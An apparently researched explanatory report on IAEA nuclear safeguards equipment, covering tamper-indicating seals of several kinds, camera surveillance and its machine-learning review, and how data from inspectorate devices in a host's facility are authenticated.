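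Evidence must also survive the intruder's attempts to restore the original state. A scratch in anodised aluminium is permanent, but a hole in a dark cabinet lets in light only until somebody covers it. Light sensors, pressure sensors and microwave beams are therefore useful only with a log that nobody can erase or forge. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) treats even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because somebody could have altered the monitoring system while it was off. This rule is sound for safeguards devices too, although it requires the inspectorate to follow up every ordinary blackout.

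### Materials that show damage to the eye

Looking for damage takes time, and two inspectors may disagree about a faint mark. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* (2021) describes an attempt to make damage unmistakable with materials that "bleed" or bruise when pierced. The researchers pursued two forms: custom-moulded enclosures with an inner layer that changes colour irreversibly in air, and a coating of tiny capsules that rupture and release colour. Inspectors could spray or paint the coating onto a container they do not own.

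The moulded material uses L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts with oxygen to form dark melanin, the pigment in human skin. The team soaks fragments of coloured water beads in an L-DOPA solution and seals them in an airtight transparent shell. If somebody drills into the shell, air gets in and the contents turn black, starting at the hole. Each piece can be identified by its random arrangement of coloured specks. To copy one, according to Sandia Lab News' *Bruised and bleeding* (2024), a counterfeiter would have to put every red, blue and green speck in the same place as in the original.

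White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, tested the material in a prototype seal. It survived drops from 3 m, and samples that had been exposed to heat turned black within one or two hours of being drilled. But the seals also darkened by themselves, within days at 55 °C and within two to four months at room temperature. White (2024), in the slides for *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, counted five false positives after three days and about 20 after 128 days in an ageing trial of 14 designs with five copies of each. At the 128-day rate, the 24,000 seals the IAEA verifies in a year would produce almost 7,000 false alarms. Samples in direct contact with a neutron source turned so black in 12 days that drilling made no visible difference.

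The researchers traced the ageing to the soft plugs through which the seal's wire passes, which seem to dry out and let in air. Samples without plugs still looked fresh after four months. The material is therefore more promising for enclosures than for wire seals, since a solid panel needs no plugs, though heat and radiation could still be a problem. By March 2026 the material had reached technology readiness level 6 out of 9, which usually means a prototype that works in a realistic environment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material for High-Value Assets* (2026) reports that tests under extreme temperatures and intense ultraviolet light were still under way. It is a sales document aimed at commercial partners, and it lists uses in medicines, drug testing, art and cargo, but not in nuclear safeguards.

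### Testing, layering and redesign

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reports independent laboratory tests in which attackers could defeat many seal designs, including expensive ones. It also concludes that simple changes to a seal, or to how it is used, can often improve it greatly, but that users almost never make them. An inspectorate therefore has reason to look for weaknesses before relying on a device, and to keep looking afterwards.

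The IAEA evaluates the security of safeguards equipment through a formal vulnerability assessment, carried out by its own staff, outside experts or both. This assessment is part of authorising equipment for use. Before authorisation, the agency must also validate the equipment by confirming that it has all the required design features and works safely and securely. If a system combines parts that have each passed on their own, the agency must still validate the combination, because there may be a weakness where, for example, a sound seal meets a sound cabinet.

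Layers can limit the damage from a weakness that the reviewers missed, but only if they cover the same route. If a cabinet has a seal on its door and a coating on its walls, somebody who goes through a wall has to defeat only the coating. A sensor inside the cabinet would add a second layer for both routes. Tolk and Stoker proposed adding eddy-current scanning as a layer at sites that already had other measures.

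Even a thorough assessment goes out of date, because attackers acquire better tools and have years to study a design. White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically, and note that a weakness in an old design remains useful to an attacker as long as the design is in service. The IAEA's standard metal seal had been in use for more than 45 years when they wrote. In 2020 the agency published about 40 requirements for a successor. One was that the seal's body, as well as its wire, should show tampering.

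## Seals: how they are identified, monitored and checked

The metal seal that the IAEA set out to replace in 2020 is about the size of a coin, and anyone with wire cutters can remove it. The evidence it provides is only as good as the container and the attachment, which is usually a wire that runs through the lid and body. If the wire passes through a hasp whose screws are on the outside, for example, somebody can unscrew the hasp, open the lid and put everything back without touching the wire or the seal, and an inspector who looked only at the seal would find nothing wrong.

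Inspectors also seal things other than nuclear material. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* lists the IAEA's own monitoring equipment and critical parts of a facility, such as the valve that an inspector sealed in 1967 at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York.

### Identity and integrity

An inspector who checks a seal has to establish both that it is the one the inspectorate attached and that nobody has opened it since. A seal in perfect condition may be a copy that an intruder fitted after destroying the original, or the original may still be in place but with its wire pulled out and pushed back in.

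A serial number does not prove a seal's identity, because anyone can stamp the same number on another piece of metal. White and colleagues say a seal needs a feature that inspectors can measure but nobody can reproduce. In passive seals, this is often a random pattern of scratches, severed fibres or scattered bits of metal that even the manufacturer could not make twice. Inspectors record the pattern at the start and compare the seal with that record later. Electronic seals use secret cryptographic keys instead. Either check proves identity only if the inspectorate keeps its reference images and keys where the host state cannot alter them.

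To show that it has been opened, a seal needs a part that changes irreversibly or records the opening. In the simplest seals, this part is a wire that has to be cut. Other designs use a pin that snaps or a beam of light that is interrupted.

### The metal cap seal

The IAEA's standard seal began as a tax seal from the US Internal Revenue Service. Richter reports that the agency was using it in the autumn of 1966, and that Brookhaven National Laboratory later developed soldering techniques to make it harder to tamper with. In the following decade, inspectors also used the seal to hold small glass dosimeters, which measure radiation exposure and could reveal that irradiated material had passed along an unauthorised route.

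The seal has a metal base and a double copper cap. Before it leaves Vienna, staff scratch the inside of the cap, melt a little solder onto it and photograph the result. At the facility, an inspector threads a multistranded wire around whatever needs sealing, brings the ends together inside the seal and snaps the cap onto the base. This takes little time, which matters where the material is radioactive. Months or years later, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open it and compare the scratches and solder smears with the original photograph.

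The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) put the usual number of these checks at 20,000 a year. In 2009 inspectors detached 19,662 seals for verification and checked 8,532 of other types in place. The total was close to the 27,900 the IAEA gave for 2021.

Examining a metal seal costs more than the material it is made from. Heidi Smartt of Sandia told Nuclear Engineering International that the material costs perhaps a dollar per seal, that the IAEA uses about 18,000 seals a year, and that checking the returned seals occupies about two staff. With 220 working days a year, each examiner would have to check about 41 seals a day, or one every 12 minutes. Assuming each examiner costs $150,000 a year, examination adds about $17 per seal.

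Smartt also called the examination relatively subjective. The staff check each seal for anything that looks or feels wrong, so the result depends partly on their experience. In 2011 the IAEA planned to reduce this dependence by reading the fine texture of the metal with a laser and testing the wire with an eddy-current probe. In 2020, in *Safeguarding the Future*, the IAEA was still asking outside companies for a seal that inspectors could authenticate without breaking it.

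The more serious weakness is the delay between removing a seal and examining it. When the inspector leaves the facility, nobody yet knows whether the old seal was genuine. If it turns out to be counterfeit, the contents may have changed before the inspector fitted the new seal, so inspectors have to return and measure the material. This adds to the time that has already passed since the intrusion. For material with a one-month timeliness goal, even a few weeks' delay in examining the seal would use up most of that month.

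Sending seals to Vienna does have advantages. Examiners can take a seal apart with laboratory equipment, out of the operator's sight. Every check also destroys the seal, so no seal stays in place longer than the interval between checks.

### A passive seal that inspectors can check on site

The IAEA responded by designing a new seal itself. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by agency staff, describes the task as balancing cost, security and usability. Inspectors use the existing seal by the thousand, so even a very secure replacement would have been impractical if it cost hundreds of dollars or took half an hour to attach. The new seal also had to be acceptable for joint use, in which the IAEA shares equipment with a state or regional authority.

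The field verifiable passive seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. Like the metal cap seal, it closes on a wire loop and contains no battery or electronics, and an inspector can attach it without tools. Its surfaces carry unique etched patterns. The main difference is its handheld reader, which has its own lens, light and software. After attaching the seal, the inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, which go to Vienna with the facility information. At the next visit, an inspector photographs the seal again with the reader and compares the new photographs with the reference set.

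An inspector who finds a mismatch while still at the cask may be able to measure the contents the same day, question the operator and secure any camera recordings before anything else is moved. The reader also records who attached and checked each seal, where and when, which staff used to write down by hand. In a store with hundreds of seals, this should prevent a fair number of clerical mistakes, which can look much like swapped seals.

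The new method lets an inspector check a seal and leave it in place, so the same seal may stay on a container for many years, and the inspectorate needs a schedule for replacing seals that still pass. The new method also depends more heavily on the reader than the old one did, since a fault in the software or a corrupted reference photograph could affect every seal that inspectors check with it. But inspectors bring the reader with them, so it is not left with the host state between visits, as cameras and seals are.

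The IAEA, which developed the new seal, says that nobody can replicate or replace it without detection. The laboratory attacks by Johnston and colleagues are a reason to treat such claims as design goals until independent attackers have had a long time to try to defeat the seal.

Deployment of the new seal has been slow. The IAEA had made a batch for pilot use by 2022 and planned to expand its use from 2023. In July 2024 the IAEA reported that the new seal was "starting to replace" the metal one, and in August 2025 that it was continuing to do so gradually. Inspectors were thus working with both seals in mid-2025, and the agency still intended to retire the metal one entirely. The 2025 report does not give the number of seals or facilities, and the total of verified seals that Xinhua reported for 2025 is not broken down by type.

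### Fibre patterns and ultrasonic bolts

Long before the field verifiable seal, the IAEA used a passive seal that inspectors could check on site, the COBRA seal. Its loop is made of many thin plastic optical fibres instead of metal wire. When an inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and severs some of the fibres at random. Light that enters one end of the loop then emerges at the other as a pattern of bright and dark points. The inspector photographs this pattern immediately and compares it with another photograph taken at the next visit.

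The loop of a COBRA seal produces its identifying pattern, whereas only the cap identifies a metal seal, not the wire. To hide a cut in the COBRA loop, someone would have to rejoin the fibres so that each point of light appeared where it had before. The fifth version, COBRA V, also has reflective metal particles scattered through its polycarbonate body. They appear in the same photograph as the fibres, so one image links the loop to the body.

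COBRA never replaced the metal cap seal, probably for practical reasons. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014), a set of Sandia training slides, notes that COBRA takes longer to install and is sensitive to radiation, and puts its use at about 1,200 seals a year. A COBRA seal also costs about $100, so 18,000 a year would cost $1.8 million. The metal seals and their examiners cost roughly $320,000 a year, based on the salaries assumed above. Savings on shipping and record-keeping would narrow the gap, but probably not close it.

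For containers at the bottom of a spent fuel pool, the IAEA can use a sealing bolt, which replaces one of the ordinary bolts in the lid. Wire loops and plastic fibre are inconvenient there because the radiation is intense and an inspector cannot get close. The bolt contains randomly arranged metal discs and a fragile element that breaks if anyone tries to remove the bolt. To check the seal, an inspector lowers a reading head onto it. The head sends ultrasonic pulses into the metal, and software compares the pattern reflected by the discs with the one recorded at installation.

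Inspectors can still identify a bolt whose fragile pin has broken, because the pin and the discs give separate signals. They can therefore tell the original bolt with a broken pin from a different bolt. Rough handling might have broken the pin, whereas a different bolt means that somebody replaced the original.

These bolts last for decades and tolerate radiation well. Inspectors use one version on stacks of fuel bundles from CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, and another on containers for fuel from light-water reactors, the most common type. Richter traces the technique to the years between 1977 and 1986, when Sandia and a European Commission laboratory at Ispra, Italy, each built an ultrasonic seal for fuel assemblies. Engineers successfully tested the two systems side by side at the Kahl reactor in Germany.

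The IAEA uses simpler passive devices for short periods. Its adhesive seal deforms if somebody peels it off and sticks it back, but the agency intends it for no more than 24 hours of use. Samples travel to the laboratory in a plastic container with a random swirl pattern from the moulding process, and the laboratory has to cut the container open to get the vial out.

### Electronic seals and their logs

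A passive seal can show that somebody has opened a container since the last visit, but not when, for how long or how many times. Every legitimate opening also uses up a seal and normally requires an inspector to attach another, which is a nuisance at a hatch that the operator has to open every week.

An electronic seal solves the problem by recording each opening and closing. The IAEA's first was VACOSS, a late-1970s design developed by the German research centre at Jülich. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, began using it after 1990. The IAEA started withdrawing it in 2006, and its manufacturer eventually stopped supporting it. The electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) replaced it.

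EOSS sends a pulse of laser light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If the light stops arriving, the loop is open, and the seal records when it opened and for how long. An intruder who cut the loop would have to splice the fibre between two pulses to avoid detection. The fibre is 9 micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair, and according to the IAEA there is no known way to splice it that quickly. The loop can be more than 1,000 m long, so one seal can secure a whole row of containers.

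The log is useful only when inspectors compare it with other records, such as the operator's declarations. Suppose an operator declares that it opened a hatch on 3 May and 9 June to load fuel, but the seal recorded those openings and a third, lasting 14 minutes, on the night of 20 May. The undeclared opening is an anomaly, and the inspectors know which part of the camera recording to check. With a metal seal, they would have found only a cut wire. If the operator had been allowed to attach replacement seals, the inspectors could not have told a declared opening from an undeclared one.

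An intruder might attack the seal's electronics rather than the loop. A foil of fine wires covers the whole inside of the EOSS housing, so drilling through it breaks a circuit, and microswitches detect anyone opening the housing. In either case the seal deletes the cryptographic keys it uses to encrypt and authenticate its data and to check that commands come from an authorised user. The seal is then unusable, and inspectors can get no further evidence from it. But the intruder cannot extract the keys and forge a record showing that the loop stayed closed, which would be worse. Key erasure is one form of tamper response that does suit safeguards, because it prevents forgery even though it cannot protect the material.

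EOSS has a separate emergency battery that lasts about ten years and always holds enough power to delete the keys, even when the main batteries are flat. Two lithium AA cells power normal operation and last two years. They sit in an outer compartment, so IAEA staff can change them without opening the protected electronics. For longer installations, the seal can draw external power. Up to 32 seals can also share one connection, so an inspector does not have to walk up to each one in a radioactive store.

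Operators or state officials may attach an EOSS seal, provided that IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. Inspectors can also read the seal remotely or link it to a camera. These features reduce the number of inspection visits, which explains much of the demand for the seal even though it costs a few thousand dollars.

The Active Universal Asymmetric Seal is now replacing EOSS. By mid-2025 the IAEA had installed the new seal in eight facilities in four states, and in 2024 the agency finished designing a wireless version. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, in which a device signs its data with a private key and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

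Other developers had already built radio seals. The T-1, which the IAEA listed in 2011, monitors a plastic fibre of at least 30 m and communicates by radio, so it needs no cables. Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array uses a fibre loop of up to 50 m and public-key authentication. Hymel gives its battery life as more than five years.

For the year to June 2025, the IAEA reported availability of more than 99.9 per cent for its systems in the field, or fewer than one failure for every 1,000 systems used. The figure combines electronic seals with cameras and radiation instruments, so the rate for seals alone could differ. Ordinary breakdowns seem to be a small problem compared with obsolescence. The IAEA has gone through two generations of electronic seal since 1990 and begun a third, while the metal cap seal of the 1960s is still in use. Each new generation requires new readers, software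 and training, and another security assessment.

### Quantum seals

A conventional fibre seal checks that the expected light pulses return. An intruder who could measure the pulses well enough might inject identical ones into the receiving end and then open the loop. In *A tamper-indicating quantum seal*, Williams, Britt and Humble (2015) tested a countermeasure at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It relies on the impossibility of perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

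Their source produces pairs of photons with entangled polarisations, which means that the two are correlated more strongly than any pair of independently prepared photons could be. One photon travels around the loop, and its partner stays in a reference fibre inside a protected enclosure. When they meet again at a beam splitter, detectors record which exit each photon takes and how it is polarised. The researchers calculate

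E = P(opposite polarisations, different exits) − P(opposite polarisations, same exit)

where P is the probability of each outcome. For the entangled state that the source produces, E is ideally 1. For photons without entanglement, including any replacement an intruder might send, it cannot exceed 1/2. A value reliably above 1/2 therefore shows that the original photon came back. In the experiment, ten seconds of data were enough to detect inauthentic light with a probability above 0.9999, with one chance in a billion of a false alarm. A year contains about 3.2 million ten-second intervals, so a seal with that error rate would raise a false alarm roughly once in 300 years.

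The same measurement can detect an intruder rerouting the fibre around the container. If the rerouting changes the fibre's length by more than about 0.3 mm, the photons no longer arrive together and E falls to 1/2 or below.

This laboratory prototype protects only the light path, so the photon source and detectors still need a tamper-indicating housing in the host's building. Like any other seal, it does not reveal a hole in the container, so for most containers the money would be better spent on examining the walls.

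### Which seal for which job

The lifetimes in this table are practical service periods, and the electronic seal is represented by EOSS.

| Seal | Reusable after opening | Where inspectors check it | Power | Lifetime | Best use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | No | Vienna, after removal | None | Months to years | Large numbers of containers and cabinets | Result comes late |
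| Field verifiable passive | No | On site | None | Years | Replacing the metal cap seal | No record of when it was opened |
| COBRA fibre-optic | No | On site | None in the seal | Months to years | Containers that need a quick check | Price and sensitivity to radiation |
| Ultrasonic bolt | No | On site, under water | None in the seal | Decades | Fuel containers and stacks in pools | Fits only suitable lids and stacks |
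| Electronic optical | Yes | On site or remotely | Batteries or external supply | Two years per set of main batteries | Hatches and stores that operators open often | Price, upkeep and obsolescence |

Passive seals have always been far more numerous than active ones. Around 2006, according to Hymel, the IAEA used about 30,000 passive seals a year and about 2,000 active ones. Price accounts for some of the difference. Another reason is that much of the material sits in containers that nobody needs to open between inspections, so a log of openings would be empty. Where the operator needs regular access and each opening would otherwise require an inspector to travel to the site, an electronic seal could pay for itself after a few openings.

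The time until the next visit matters too, and inspectors cannot always predict it. In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the first aim of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). If an electronic seal runs on its own batteries, inspectors would have to reach it within about two years, and the host state decides whether they can. A passive seal has no batteries to run down during a long dispute over access.

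## Camera surveillance: what images can and cannot show

A camera can cover a whole hall, including doors that the operator opens every day and casks that nobody has sealed, whereas a seal covers only one lid or door. Inspectors use cameras to record whether a large, slow operation took place. A loaded cask of spent fuel can weigh more than 100 tonnes, so moving it requires a crane, and refuelling a light-water reactor can take weeks. Still pictures taken a few minutes apart are enough to record such work.

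The inspectorate uses the cameras to watch for events such as a crane carrying a cask, even if nobody is in the picture. It has no interest in a worker who is just walking through the hall with a clipboard.

According to Fournier (2016), in *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*, the IAEA puts cameras in stores, around spent fuel ponds and along every route nuclear material could take. Cameras also support other equipment. For example, while an unattended instrument measures a series of items, a camera can record which item is which and whether anyone interferes with the instrument.

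### From film to digital modules

The IAEA began with film cameras, then moved to videotape and later to digital images. It attributes these changes mostly to the commercial market, which determines what equipment an inspectorate can buy. Digital cameras also suit safeguards better. They have far fewer moving parts, so less can break down while inspectors are away. Software can search digital images, and the camera can sign and encrypt them before sending them to Vienna.

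During the changeover from analogue to digital video, Nuclear Engineering International described field tests of three competing systems, from France, Germany and the United States. Better reliability was still only a hope. The magazine's ideal system would detect changes in the scene, respond to triggers such as an opening door or a rise in radiation, store images locally, have a backup battery, and work either alone or in a network.

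The DCM-14 digital camera module combined most of these functions in one compact unit. It digitised the picture from a standard video camera, compressed it and kept a local copy, so a failed data link did not destroy the evidence. It also managed power to keep the system running as long as possible during a power cut. The IAEA built five standard systems around it, from a self-contained single camera to a network of up to 16 cameras. In one version, a cable linked the camera to a separate recorder, so inspectors could service the recorder somewhere safer than the camera's location.

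The IAEA looked several times over the years for suitable commercial security cameras, which might seem cheaper, but found none that could run unattended for long periods in harsh conditions with the necessary security. Those that came close would have needed expensive modifications.

The IAEA commissioned the Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS) to replace the DCM-14 systems as they approached the end of their working lives. It planned to start the replacement in 2012 and finish by 2020. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that the switch to cameras based on the newer DCM-C5 and DCM-A1 modules was almost complete. Because the changeover took so long, inspectors had to work with two generations of equipment at once, and the IAEA had to adapt its review software to read both.

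### Inside the current system

An NGSS camera has a sealed, tamper-indicating core module that holds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic keys. Because everything sensitive is inside the core, outside technicians can install or exchange other parts without casting doubt on the images. This makes it easier for the IAEA to share the cameras with a state or another inspectorate.

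Each camera stores its own images. In larger installations, it also sends them to a central rack, where every camera has a separate module for storage, processing and power. A fault in one module should therefore affect only one camera, and a technician can replace the module.

One NGSS camera can record up to four fields of view at once, and with a fisheye lens it covers more than 180 degrees, so in some places it can replace several older cameras. This saves equipment and cabling, but if the camera fails or something blocks it, the inspectorate loses all four views.

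The camera can take a picture every second, and other devices can trigger it. An electronic seal on a hatch could start a rapid series of pictures when somebody opens its loop. It is sensible to keep taking pictures at fixed intervals as well, so that a failed trigger does not leave the record empty.

Batteries keep the system running when the external supply fails. In the DCM-14 generation, they could power a server system for six cameras for about 48 hours and a portable single camera for up to 100 days.

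### Choosing the picture interval

Surveillance cameras take pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more, according to Fournier. Cameras at enrichment plants record more often than those in storage facilities, where moving material requires a crane. Still pictures use less battery power than continuous film and are easier to process and analyse.

The IAEA sets the interval between images so that the camera will record at least two of any item being moved, because a single image may show that a cask is out of place but not which way it is going. If the fastest credible move keeps the item in view for *T* minutes and the camera takes an image every *d* minutes, it will record at least *T*/*d* images, rounded down.

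For example, if moving a cask takes at least 30 minutes in view and the camera takes a picture every 10 minutes, the camera will record the move at least three times, one more than the rule requires. Over a year it will take 6 × 24 × 365 = 52,560 pictures. The memory card in a single-camera DCM-14 system held up to 150,000, enough for nearly three years. At one picture per second, the same card would be full in less than two days.

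The third picture is a reserve for interruptions:

| Loss of light or power | Pictures lost | Time between usable pictures | Fewest pictures of a 30-minute move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 20 minutes | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 30 minutes | 1 |
| 40 minutes | 4 | 50 minutes | 0 |

After a 40-minute loss of images, the inspector can no longer rule out that a cask moved. The pictures from the rest of the year are still good evidence, but they don't cover the gap.

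How much a gap in usable pictures matters depends on where the camera points. If it covers a store and every cask is visible, the next usable picture will show whether one has gone. Replacing a cask with a dummy would take two moves, which need at least 60 minutes with one crane, so some part of the exchange would appear in a picture. If the camera covers only a doorway, later pictures cannot show whether a cask left during the gap, and inspectors would have to check the seals in the store and count the casks, or measure them again.

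A backup battery keeps the camera working when the power fails, but its pictures will be black if the hall's lights run on the same supply. The IAEA therefore developed a battery-powered LED lamp for use in air and under water. The interval between pictures also depends on an estimate of the shortest time the operator would need to complete a move, and that estimate may become too long if the operator installs a faster crane.

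### Reviewing the images

Review software first decrypts the images, confirms that they are authentic and marks the times when the scene changed. An inspector then compares these changes with the operator's declarations, as is done with the log of an electronic seal. If the images show an undeclared movement, the inspector has to find out what it was. If a declared transfer is missing from the images, either the declaration is wrong or something obstructed the camera.

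Inspectors used the General Advanced Review Station Software for the DCM-14 systems. It worked much like an ordinary media player and could display footage from several cameras together and enhance poor images. The current program is Next Generation Surveillance Review.

Conventional motion detection reacts to differences between pictures and does not recognise objects. It may flag a cask transfer, but also a cleaner with a trolley, an empty crane, a light coming on or a reflection in the pool. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example of 700 events for manual review in six months. At three minutes each, an inspector would need 35 hours to review them.

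*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the volume of images from IAEA cameras is still growing, although the number of cameras is about the same as in 2016. The newer cameras' higher resolution and faster picture rates probably explain part of the increase. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* (Wolfart, Casado Coscolla and Sequeira, 2022) reports that a growing number of facilities require analysis in near real time, which is hard to achieve if an inspector has to go through hundreds of harmless events first.

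### Machine-learning review

Machine-learning systems are designed to shorten the list by recognising what moved. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) describes an early IAEA trial with two American laboratories, in which the team trained a neural network to locate spent fuel casks. On a set of 475 surveillance images, the network reached a mean average precision of 92.9 per cent. This score combines how many of the casks the network finds with how many of its detections are correct, so it does not mean that the network missed 7.1 per cent of the casks. The team also had some initial success with a second network that used video clips to detect when a cask entered or left a pool.

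The IAEA then concentrated on CANDU power plants, where operators move casks from the fuel ponds to dry storage and reviewing the images is especially laborious. In *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System*, Thomas, Pollack and colleagues (2024) found the new system far more accurate in tests than the usual motion detection. The system runs on dedicated servers, where it analyses images from remotely connected cameras, and flags events in the review program for an inspector to interpret. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan.

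A model trained on one plant's casks may be of little use at another plant with different containers and camera angles. Labelling thousands of pictures for each plant takes an inspectorate too long, and Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues note in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance* that the images are too sensitive to send to an outside contractor.

The Next Generation Model Trainer, a European tool, deals with this by training a separate model for each camera and area of interest. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) combine a general vision model pre-trained on other images with a small classifier that chooses between only two categories, such as "cask present" and "no cask". Inspectors label the images themselves. To save them time, the software selects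 the images from which the model would learn most and extends the inspectors' labels to similar images.

The Joint Research Centre reports that the tool cut the number of events in its example by 98 per cent, from 700 to 11. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take about half an hour. Developers from the centre, Euratom and the IAEA ran a validation campaign at the inspectorates, and by May 2026 Euratom was introducing the tool at nuclear installations across the EU. The IAEA plans to add it to its own review program, alongside its existing method of recognising objects.

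The 98 per cent figure measures the work saved and is little guide to accuracy, since a program that flagged nothing would save 100 per cent. The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, says that it still finds everything that matters, but gives no rate of missed events. That rate is hard to establish when relevant events are rare. Even if all 11 remaining events were real and the tool had missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 24 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the tool would have to find about 300 real events without missing any.

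The worst error in reviewing surveillance images is to miss an undeclared movement, because nothing in the operator's records would prompt anyone to look for it. Missing a declared transfer is not very serious, because the inspector will notice that the declaration has no matching event and go back to the images. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of an inspector's time.

This error is also the hardest to test for. Inspectors train the models on pictures of ordinary operations, but somebody diverting fuel might use an unfamiliar container or cover the cask with a tarpaulin. A model trained to detect standard casks could miss both, although simple motion detection would probably flag them. Taking several pictures of each move helps only if the model's errors are independent, but a tarpaulin would hide the cask in every picture.

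Spot checks of the events the software dismissed can reveal a common error but are unlikely to catch a single diversion. If one of the 689 dismissed events in the European example were an illicit transfer, an inspector who checked 70 of them at random would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding it. At sensitive locations, it would be safer to keep motion detection running during hours when the operator has declared no activity and have an inspector review everything it flags.

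The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025) suggests using models that handle both images and text to detect unexpected movements. Puyleart and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have built research tools of this kind, in which the user describes in words what to look for. They used the tools to process images from a training exercise overnight and showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the text prompts, but their approval doesn't show how many events the tools would miss. In 2025, the IAEA held that AI could help with review but could not replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

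### What the images leave open

Better review cannot recover information the camera never recorded. A cask looks the same from outside whether it contains spent fuel, concrete or nothing, and cameras do not measure radiation. Inspectors therefore often study images together with data from radiation detectors. If a detector registers a sudden rise, the images can show that a crane was carrying fuel past it at the time. *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019) argues that it would be desirable to check the contents of a closed cask or repository without opening it.

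The same review points out that somebody can unplug or block a camera, on purpose or by accident. A host state can also have cameras removed, as Iran did in 2022. Even a working camera shows only what is in its line of sight, so one stack of containers may hide another, and a hole in the far side of a wall will not appear in the picture. In 2011 the IAEA was evaluating sensors that would trigger the camera when they detected somebody breaking through a wall.

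An intruder might also hold a photograph of the quiet hall in front of the lens. The camera would sign the image, and the signature would be valid, because it shows which camera took the picture, not whether the scene was real. The IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder for its DCM-14 cameras to counter this, presumably by detecting that the photograph was only a few centimetres away.

New sensors may ease some of these limits. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists non-optical surveillance and cameras that tolerate any climate among the agency's 17 highest priorities for outside support. A sensor that does not need visible light could keep recording if the lights failed.

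Surveillance images are often clear but hard to interpret. Suppose a crane carries a cask out of view towards the maintenance bay and brings back one that looks the same three hours later. The crew may have replaced a gasket, removed some of the fuel or exchanged the whole cask, and the images would look the same in each case. If the lid has a seal that inspectors can identify and it is intact, a gasket replacement becomes much more likely, provided that the crew could reach the gasket without opening the lid. If there is no seal, inspectors will probably have to measure the fuel.

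## Authenticating equipment and data in a facility the inspector does not control

A picture of a quiet hall is useful evidence only if the inspectorate's camera took it at the recorded time and nobody has altered it since. Yet the camera has spent months in a building owned by the inspected party. Authentication is the assurance that data are genuine and come from the stated device. It depends on cryptography as well as seals, sealed housings and careful handling of the equipment.

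### The two-sided trust problem

Designers of safeguards equipment assume a very capable opponent. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. It can probably obtain a copy of the device to practise on, and it can make an exact replacement for any housing it damages. It may know of unpublished software flaws. It has complete access to every cable outside a sealed enclosure and can pick up an instrument's stray electromagnetic emissions to learn when a measurement is under way.

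Operators and national authorities often respond to these restrictions by asking why the IAEA does not trust them. Tolk, of Sandia, and Zendel, of the IAEA, answer that trusting them would in many cases let the host alter the equipment or the data, so the IAEA's conclusions would no longer be independent. IAEA staff could extend that trust only if the director general directed them to.

The host is concerned that a camera watching casks may also record a commercial process, and that an instrument connected to a crane might interfere with the crane. Richter explains that under the IAEA's agreement with Euratom and its member states, the agency may install surveillance equipment only if the parties have agreed to it and specified it in writing. The model additional protocol requires the agency to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment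 handbook, states also have the right to know what kind of information a remote monitoring system transmits and to have that information encrypted in transit.

Encryption can make one of these concerns worse, because if only the IAEA can decrypt a camera's data, the host cannot check that the camera sends only what the two sides agreed. If the camera signs its images without encrypting them, the host can read them but cannot change them without being detected. This is a reasonable solution where the images contain nothing the host could exploit.

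Authentication also protects an honest host. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) points out that without authentication, a data error or interference by an unknown third party could lead to a legitimate plant being suspected of diversion.

### Four properties that can fail separately

The IAEA handbook calls data trustworthy if they come from the intended source, have not changed in transit and belong to a particular time frame. It uses "authenticity" to mean proof of both origin and integrity. The table separates origin from integrity because either can fail without the other.

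| Property | Meaning | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of origin | The data come from the stated device | An identical camera in another hall sends complete, unaltered images under the first camera's name |
| Integrity | The data are as the device produced them | A damaged disk corrupts part of an image from the right camera |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the data | The operator copies genuine images from an unencrypted cable |
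| Availability | Inspectors can get the data when they need them | The power fails and the camera takes no pictures |

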